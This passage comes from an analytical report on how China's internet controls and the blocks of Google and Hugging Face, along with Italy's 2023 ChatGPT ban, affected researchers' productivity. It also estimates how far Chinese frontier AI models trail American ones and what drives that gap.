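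This design has a big advantage over comparing the mainland with Hong Kong because both groups of firms were in mainland China. Kong and colleagues also controlled for yearly changes in each industry and each province, so a new subsidy for the whole electronics industry, for example, would not distort the result. But firms that cite foreign patents probably differ from other firms in many ways. If officials began to reward firms for the number of patents they filed, firms with simple domestic inventions could have filed more, and firms that cited foreign patents would then have appeared to fall behind.

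The evidence on local filters is also mixed. Kong and colleagues found bigger losses in regions with their own web filters, as one would expect if blocked information caused the losses. Hussinger and Palladini found no such difference among economists.

### Inventors after 2014

Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, studied the complete block of June 2014. They used American patents to compare inventors in mainland China with inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who worked on similar technologies.

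The study focused more on how widely inventors searched for ideas than on how many patents they filed. A battery engineer, for example, can combine existing battery patents or borrow something from biology. Inventors who stay close to what they already know tend to make small improvements, while those who search further afield fail more often but are more likely to produce something new. After the block, inventors in China drew on a narrower range of technologies and on more familiar ideas than inventors elsewhere. The estimated economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000 each.

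The papers and patents themselves were still online, and people could open most of the specialist databases. Zheng and Wang argue that Google had mainly helped inventors discover things they didn't know to look for. Inventors in fields close to basic science lost more, while those with many collaborators lost less, probably because colleagues can help them make some of the same discoveries.

The last result looks worrying for AI, where new products often depend on recent research. But the study covers only inventions important enough to patent in the United States, and its comparison group includes Japan and South Korea, whose economies were at a different stage from China's. Matching patents by technology reduces these differences but can't remove them all. The loss of value is an average across all kinds of invention, so the loss for software alone is unknown.

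### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is the only country covered here that suddenly lost an AI service many people already used. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI shut off access there. The ban ended on 28 April.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), written three weeks into Italy's ban on ChatGPT, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time setting up these tools.

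The headline figure covers only software releases, the finished versions that programmers publish for others to install. On an ordinary day, about 24 in every 1,000 programmers in the affected group published one, and the ban cut that to about 12. Total activity on GitHub didn't clearly change. The drop in releases appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile.

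A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days on either side of the ban. It found no clear overall change in output. Experienced users closed fewer "issues" (the fault reports and requests that programmers work through). Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code.

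Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because it often gave them wrong answers. The revised study cites research in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, and people missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. The data do not show who used it or for what.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over 16 weeks and found nearly the opposite for beginners:

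| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main measure | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user produced anything that day | Amount of code work each week |
| Overall result | Down about 50% for two working days | No clear change | Down 6.4% during the ban |
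| Less experienced users | Not studied by the same definition | More output, of better quality | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although the statistical evidence was weak. After the ban ended, Italian users reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more than before it began. Beginners' output had not fully recovered four weeks later.

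The difference in length between the periods studied doesn't explain the disagreement. In the first week of the ban, which covers the same working days as the 2024 study, Bonabi and colleagues found output 7.9% lower. They found no clear gap in the second and third weeks, then a 7.4% drop in the fourth. That week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The study adjusted for the number of working days, but it may not have accounted for people who also took the Monday off.

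The choice of measure probably matters more. Someone who makes one small change to a program and someone who makes twenty both count as having produced something that day, but only the second adds much to a weekly total. Under the ban, programmers could have worked on as many days as before but got less done. The studies also define beginners differently. The 2024 study counted about half of all users as beginners, while the later one counted only the newest quarter.

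The two teams also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues found that neither had yet launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as the programmer types, stayed available throughout. Bonabi and colleagues looked for signs that people had switched to it by comparing programming languages it supported well with those it didn't, and found a similar drop in both.

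Together, the Italian studies make a lasting collapse in programming very unlikely and a modest loss plausible. They do not show whether beginners or experts suffered more. VPNs were legal and easy to get in Italy, so the same ban in China could have caused a longer disruption for anyone without a lawful connection.

### Losing American co-authors

An American policy offers a rough check on the losses reported in the Google studies. From November 2018 to early 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, though most of the prosecutions were for other offences. Many of the cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. The campaign made joint research with China harder to fund and frightened some American scientists away from such work.

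*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with American co-authors to those who had worked closely with Europeans. The campaign and related American restrictions reduced yearly citations to the first group by an estimated 6%, and the group's publications in top journals fell by about 9%. The most productive researchers and those in fields led by the United States lost the most, much as the top economists did after Google's withdrawal.

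Even the 6% is disputed. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied the wider effects of US–China tension. They found that productivity fell among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, but did not find the same decline among researchers in China. Scientists in China did, however, cite American research less.

The estimate that economists lost 30% of their citations when they lost easy access to a search engine may be too high. Other researchers lost only 6% of theirs when they lost close colleagues in the world's leading scientific country, which seems like a bigger setback. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups worked in different fields and different decades, and a scientist can often find a new co-author in China.

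### What carries over to AI labs

These studies support the limited conclusion that losing a widely used source of information can reduce the output of people who depend on it, at least for a while. Whether that applies to an AI lab depends partly on how much one trusts the comparisons.

A national block affects everyone in the country at once, so a study of a block in Italy or mainland China has only one affected country, even if it includes tens of thousands of people. Both Italian teams calculated their margins of error mainly from differences between individual programmers, so those margins don't fully reflect the chance that Italian programmers as a group had a slow week for some other reason. Kong and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing firms within China, which probably makes theirs the most convincing of the Google studies.

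A similar study of AI labs would be even harder. Hugging Face became inaccessible in September 2023, and the United States tightened its controls on AI chips the following month. If Chinese labs fell behind foreign ones that winter, a simple before-and-after comparison could not show which change caused it. China also has only a few frontier labs, compared with more than a thousand economists in the smallest of these groups, so one unusually good or bad model could change the result.

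#### Better substitutes

Chinese substitutes have improved greatly since 2010. In a 2011 national survey, 44% of respondents complained about junk information and bad links on Baidu. Today an engineer can ask technical questions of a Chinese chatbot trained on a huge amount of foreign text, and can download most popular models and packages from Chinese sites.

The blocks may have helped some Chinese substitutes grow. Zhou, in *Essays on Institution and Innovation*, found that Chinese apps gained 30% more users after the firewall blocked foreign apps that did the same job. More users bring more revenue and data, but don't necessarily make a product as good as the one it replaced.

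China also now produces much more of the science its own inventors use. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked Chinese patents to scientific papers through the phrases they shared. By 2025, papers from China accounted for a larger share of the science behind these patents than papers from the United States, except in biotechnology and some other fields. Losing foreign search results would therefore probably do less damage now than it did in 2010.

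People also find ways to keep using a tool they want, as Bao and colleagues found with Chinese scientists and ChatGPT. But they seldom look for something they have never heard of, which is probably why nearly half the students in Chen and Yang's experiment did not use their free access to the uncensored internet.

An engineer at a lab may likewise never see the foreign discussion that would have suggested a different approach. Zheng and Wang found this kind of loss among inventors, and better Chinese copies of well-known files would do little to prevent it.

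#### Economists and engineers

An economist at a mainland university in 2010 had much worse access to foreign information than an engineer at a frontier lab has now. VPNs were less common and less reliable. Even in 2015, only 26% of 371 staff and students surveyed at Tsinghua, a top Chinese university, said they could regularly get past the firewall with a VPN. A lab with a licensed line can now give every engineer a steady connection.

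Economists at universities in China's two main programmes for building elite institutions lost as much as the other economists. Hussinger and Palladini had thought these universities might have approved access to Google, but they had no data on who did. The result may therefore mean that such access didn't help, or that few of these economists had it.

The government also has reasons to spare the users it considers most valuable. According to *Damocles's Switchboard*, a study of the politics of internet control, the state shields some foreign businesses that depend on knowledge, because hurting them would have immediate economic costs. Chinese frontier labs are valuable enough for officials to make similar allowances, although they are not foreign.

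Large teams probably have another advantage, since the inventors with many collaborators and the economists with foreign co-authors lost less than others did. Unlike a self-taught student, a researcher at a frontier lab has many collaborators and usually some colleagues who have studied or worked abroad. The average results from the Google studies therefore probably describe students and small startups better than they describe the labs.

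However, the top economists and inventors in fields close to science lost the most, which suggests that people near the frontier have the most to lose from poor access. That would matter a great deal if a lab lost its connections abroad. As long as it keeps them, the finding is better evidence of the value of those connections than of the harm done by the Great Firewall.

#### Papers, patents and models

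If a block reduced researchers' output at a lab, the lab's next model would not necessarily be worse by the same percentage. A model also depends on computing power and data, and most research ideas are never used in a finished model. Losing 28% of the papers in a field might not affect a lab at all if the missing papers were minor, but missing a single important method could delay it by months.

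As a rough illustration, suppose a lab needs 12 months to build a new model, and programming holds up progress for four of them while training runs and tests take the rest. If losing a foreign coding assistant cut the lab's programming output by 6.4%, the estimate from Italy, the programming would take about eight days longer. If the cut were 15.2%, the estimate for beginners, it would take about three weeks longer.

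The Italian figures may be too low for this purpose, because a coding assistant in 2026 does far more of an engineer's work than ChatGPT did in spring 2023. They may also be too high, because an engineer who loses Claude can switch to a capable Chinese assistant the same day.

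## Whether the controls slow Chinese frontier AI

Delays of a few days or weeks would be hard to spot in the models that Chinese labs release. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available American one. That gap is far smaller than the most pessimistic forecasts of 2023, but it doesn't show how much the controls slow the labs, because nobody can observe how good their models would have been without the controls.

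### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the capability gap between Chinese and American models in months, by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score on a set of tests. The estimate depends on which tests they use and which models they count.

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

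Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. Between 2023 and December 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Epoch AI separately found that in the first part of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. The two gaps tend to be similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

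Artificial Analysis also ranks current models in its Intelligence Index, and it changed the index's tests in late October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 just before the change, three points below the leader. On the new version it scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Why have American models pulled ahead again?). The new index includes more software engineering, more scientific research and more unpublished questions. Anthropic also released a stronger model between the two rankings, so the new tests explain only part of the wider gap.

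Unpublished tests tend to make Chinese models look worse. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two. CAISI gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chose the values that best fitted the results under this formula for the chance of success:

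p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek came much closer to GPT-5.5 on some subjects than on others. It scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of competition maths problems, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test,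 or train on its questions by accident.

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model on each day | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, first part of 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model from any country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, partly on unpublished tests | About 8 months |
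| Artificial Analysis, late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading model, on the Intelligence Index | 47 points against 65 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to reach its score | 93 days |

Converting points into months is also imprecise. Epoch AI's four-month gap in 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps, and a lab can fall several points behind in a single week.

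The gap is therefore probably longer than three months for long or unfamiliar tasks, and may be closer to eight. All these measures cover only publicly available models, and labs in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

### The gap after the Hugging Face block

By Epoch AI's measure, the gap between US and Chinese frontier models widened after Hugging Face became inaccessible in China in September 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, so the gap grew from about six months in September to 14 months in May.

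This is weak evidence against the block, because the gap had been growing in the same way since March. Any lab would have needed time, money and chips to match GPT-4, even with perfect access to foreign sites. The American chip controls of October 2023 make the comparison even less clear.

The gap then narrowed while Hugging Face stayed blocked. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a combination of four tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released the following month, 130 days behind. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's index found the gap fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. The 2023 and 2026 figures may not come from the same tests.

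The block may still have done harm, even if the gap narrowed. Better model designs, more experience and distillation could have narrowed the gap by more than the block widened it. The block's effects could also have been delayed, since a lab that released a model in early 2024 had probably collected some of its data and tools before September 2023.

### The argument that the controls hold China back

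Many Chinese engineers expected the block to do lasting damage. One, quoted by L-Squared, wrote on Zhihu that the country was ensuring "we will inevitably be behind" by shutting itself off. A former GitHub employee argued this most fully in a November 2023 newsletter essay, *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI*. It predicted that China would trail by two to four years for a long time, possibly forever, even if the United States lifted its chip sanctions.

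The essay first argued that good models need good datasets, and that many of the best are on Hugging Face, which Chinese developers could no longer access freely. It also suggested that the site was blocked because of its datasets. For example, one popular set of test questions marks "All Chinese people speak Mandarin" as a wrong answer.

Datasets matter, but the block doesn't stop a frontier lab from getting them. A reader commented on the essay that anyone could use a VPN, and Z.ai was still training on a dataset hosted on Hugging Face in 2025. The block makes unusual datasets harder to find, especially for people without a good connection, but that is a much smaller problem than losing access to them.

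The essay also argued that Chinese text couldn't fill the gap. People in China often use puns and coded spellings to get past censors, so a model trained on their posts learns misleading connections between words. The same reader thought this was the one problem China couldn't solve.

Problems with Chinese social media data may well make a chatbot worse at informal Chinese, but they don't fit the pattern of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model trailed most on tasks such as rewriting programs and solving abstract puzzles, which hardly depend on Chinese social media. Chinese labs also train on a great deal of foreign text and code.

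The rules gave regulators 30 working days to handle a registration application, but companies reportedly waited two to three months. The essay also warned that a delay of that length could become permanent in such a fast-moving field.

If registration delays each model's release by three months, the tenth model is still only three months late. The lag would grow only if waiting also slowed work on the next model, perhaps because the lab had less revenue or user feedback. But engineers can usually start on the next model while lawyers deal with the regulator.

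But three months is about as long as the whole gap Raschka measured. If labs hold back finished models until regulators approve them, registration could explain a large part of the gap. Nobody seems to have published how long recent models waited for approval.

The forecast of a two-to-four-year gap was clearly too pessimistic, since the gap never exceeded 14 months on Epoch AI's measure. But the controls do slow many small tasks and keep some engineers out of foreign discussions, so Chinese labs could still be somewhat further behind than they would otherwise be.

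### The argument from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

Chinese labs did very well while the controls were in force, which is an obvious objection to the claim that the controls slow them. DeepSeek became world-famous, and Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it behind the best American models, but noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the frontier of Chinese AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American leaders.

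Chinese labs lead in open-weight models. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three months further behind than Kimi, although Amazon doesn't face the Great Firewall and can buy the best chips. But the strongest American labs keep their best weights private, so Kimi's lead over Ergo is weak evidence of how the two countries compare overall.

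Some people go further and argue that the barriers helped China by forcing it to build its own platforms. ModelScope grew enormously after the Hugging Face block, and the block probably sent it some users. But it also had Alibaba's money and many more good Chinese models to host, so it would very likely have grown anyway.

The best evidence that barriers can encourage local development concerns American restrictions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers on GitHub "forked" language-model projects, or made their own copies to modify. Around major American policy events, forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, about one extra fork every seven weeks, compared with a rise of 0.012 for American projects.

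The timing fits the idea that restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but other events in Chinese AI during the same weeks could also explain the activity. Forks also don't show that models improved. All this activity took place on an American site that the Great Firewall doesn't block, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers used American open models heavily too. If anything, this suggests that access to foreign sites helped China's open-source AI.

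DeepSeek's success shows that a lab can get close to the frontier under the controls, but the lab might have got there sooner without them. Critics of the controls reasonably argue that China might otherwise have been ahead, since it has a huge number of engineers and publishes more AI research than any other country.

Nobody can prove that reply wrong, but it holds only if the controls set the best Chinese lab back by more than about three months. Anyone who makes it also has to explain how that lab would have overtaken American rivals that had far more computing power and money.

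### Chips, money, people and distillation

The gap in computing power between Chinese and American models is large. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. It estimates that, among American models from the same year, GPT-5 took 16 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 about 120 times as many, though it labels both of these estimates as speculative.

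More computing power doesn't produce a proportionally better model. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on Epoch AI's index, although Grok 4 came out four months earlier. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that better software had already weakened the American chip controls. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20, a slower chip that American rules allowed at the time.

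Chip shortages still hurt Chinese labs. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Chips being used to serve customers aren't available to train the next model. Qi expects the problem to get worse as labs train models to work as agents, which requires each model to attempt huge numbers of practice tasks.

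Money is an equally obvious difference. The Next Web reported that Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The comparison probably exaggerates China's disadvantage, because it leaves out state funding and much of what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends mostly on economics. A lab with more revenue can pay for bigger training runs.

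There is less evidence that a shortage of talent holds China back. The same Stanford report found that the flow of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from overseas. Information controls could still drive good researchers abroad or discourage them from coming home, but no figures seem to separate that effect from the effects of pay, politics or visas.

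Distillation may have made the gap look smaller. If Chinese labs learned a lot from Claude's answers, their scores partly reflect American research and could hide some of the damage that information controls do. In that case, the gap could also grow without any new action by Beijing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month lag and blamed export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and the American crackdown on distillation.

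American labs may also be increasing their lead by using their own models for research. Qi cites a November 2026 study in which METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR thought the main reason was probably the company's use of AI in its own research, but the estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, a Chinese lab without Claude could fall behind quickly, though it would lack Claude mostly because Anthropic refuses to sell to it.

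Chips and money seem to explain most of the gap much better than information controls do. Both differ between the two countries by a factor of ten or more, and both affect every large training run. The Great Firewall, by contrast, mainly slows tasks that a frontier lab can still do lawfully.

### What the labs' leaders blame

The heads of Chinese labs also talk mainly about chips. In July 2024, Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

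Liang also thought that Chinese labs got less out of the chips they had, estimating that the best ones needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs for the same result. By this estimate, weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from their data doubled it again.

Poor access to informal foreign knowledge could have caused some of that inefficiency. But Liang did not blame the Great Firewall, and American labs also hide their methods from one another. The estimate is also out of date. DeepSeek released V3 five months later, and its low training cost surprised many foreign engineers.

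A shortage of computing power was still the main complaint at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. Lin said American labs could devote a lot of computing power to research on the next generation of models, while Chinese labs needed most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), warned that the gap might be widening.

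These statements are useful evidence about chips but weaker evidence about censorship. A Chinese executive can criticise American export controls without risk, and may even please officials by doing so, but criticising the Great Firewall could cause trouble for a company that needs the CAC to register its next chatbot. The engineer who campaigned against the Hugging Face block used a pseudonym.

Liang's remark about chips is still believable, because DeepSeek put great effort into designs that save computing power.

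### Four days or 100 days?

Two simple calculations illustrate how large the effect on a frontier lab could be. Neither uses data from a lab.

For the low figure, suppose that staff lose 2% of their working time, or about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week, to failed downloads, broken mirrors and fruitless searches. Suppose also that progress rises with the square root of effort, because extra researchers partly repeat each other's work and share the same chips. The lab then progresses at √0.98, or about 99%, of its normal speed. After a year it is just under four days behind.

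The high figure comes from assuming that a lab's progress falls by the full 28% that Hussinger and Palladini found for economists' publications after Google's withdrawal. In a year, the lab would then make the progress it would otherwise have made in 263 days, leaving it 102 days behind.

Both are cases of one formula:

Days behind after a year = 365 × [1 − (1 − s)ᵃ]

Here s is the share of effort lost, and a measures how strongly progress depends on effort. With a = ½, progress is proportional to the square root of effort. With a = 1, losing 10% of effort means losing 10% of progress.

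| Effort lost | Days behind if a = ½ | Days behind if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 19 | 37 |
| 28% | 55 | 102 |

The share of effort lost affects the length of the delay most. Raising it from 2% to 28% makes the delay about 14 times as long, while changing a from ½ to 1 about doubles it. The share also has the least evidence behind it. A lab could work it out from its own records of failed downloads and interrupted work, but none has published such records.

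Whether losses add up from year to year also matters. If they do, a lab losing 102 days a year would have lost about 330 days between September 2023 and December 2026. Without the controls, Kimi K3.1 Pro would then have been about eight months ahead of the best American models, which is hard to believe given Moonshot's shortage of chips. At four days a year, the total loss would be less than two weeks.

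Losses probably don't add up in full, because a lab that falls behind can copy methods that others have since published. A total loss of 100 days would be just enough to explain the present gap. The claim that China would have been ahead without the controls therefore depends on a loss close to the high figure, which is based on the assumption that an engineer with a licensed line is affected as much as an economist who lost access to Google.

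The low figure could be wrong too, because it counts only wasted time and leaves out useful ideas that engineers never come across. Missing one such idea could set a lab back further than slow connections do in a whole year. A well-connected frontier lab seems most likely to lose between a few days and a few weeks a year in total, but this is a judgement about access rather than a measurement of progress.

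### Newcomers, small firms and unusual ideas

The controls probably harm people outside the leading labs more than the labs themselves. L-Squared expected the Hugging Face block to hurt beginners, individual programmers and companies offering AI services to the public the most. The concern about beginners still applies, but the one about companies has faded because the current national standard left out the draft rules that prompted it.

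Only well-funded companies can afford to pre-train a frontier model, but harm to small firms could still slow frontier labs. A small firm can adapt an open-weight model, build better tools or try out a new method on a small scale, and frontier labs can adopt whatever works. They also hire people who first learned at a university, at a startup or at home. The reader who replied to the 2023 essay thought that harm to small firms hardly mattered, since only well-funded companies could afford to build large language models at all.

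The record of new companies fits this worry but doesn't confirm it. Moonshot and DeepSeek both started in 2023, before the lasting Hugging Face block, and Zhipu and MiniMax are older. No well-known Chinese frontier lab seems to have started since. The rising cost of training would explain the lack of new labs just as well, and investors may have preferred companies that already had good models.

The controls' effect on unusual ideas is even harder to measure. In the same 2024 interview, Liang said that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than a lag of one or two years. At the January 2026 conference, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that China didn't have enough people willing to take big risks on new approaches. He mentioned the economy, business conditions and culture as reasons, and neither he nor Liang blamed information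 controls.

DeepSeek's work shows that original research is possible under the controls. Its V2 model used a new design that greatly reduced the memory needed to answer questions. Chip shortages also influence what researchers study. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models, after the American chip controls of 2022. Evidence that Chinese AI research had become narrower would therefore not be enough to establish whether chip shortages or blocked websites were responsible.

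Comparisons within China would avoid much of that problem. Henan's provincial filter blocks many sites that people in neighbouring provinces can open, while chip controls and national AI rules are the same on both sides of the border. Economists could count how many people in each province published their first machine-learning project on GitHub before and after the filter appeared. They would first have to check which of Henan's additional blocks matter to programmers. Hugging Face is blocked in all of these provinces, so the comparison would show only the effect of those additional blocks.

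Hainan allows the opposite test, because some employees there gained wider access in 2025. Researchers would have to exclude companies that moved to the island for better internet, since those companies probably needed foreign sites more than others did. To study how quickly new ideas spread, researchers could measure how many weeks mainland papers take to use a method first published abroad, and compare that with papers from Hong Kong and Singapore. Separate figures for frontier labs, ordinary universities and small firms would show which groups fall behind.

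The most convincing test would adapt Chen and Yang's experiment to computer science students. Researchers would give unrestricted internet access to a random half of the students at several ordinary universities, then compare the two groups' projects and jobs a few years later. They would need official approval.
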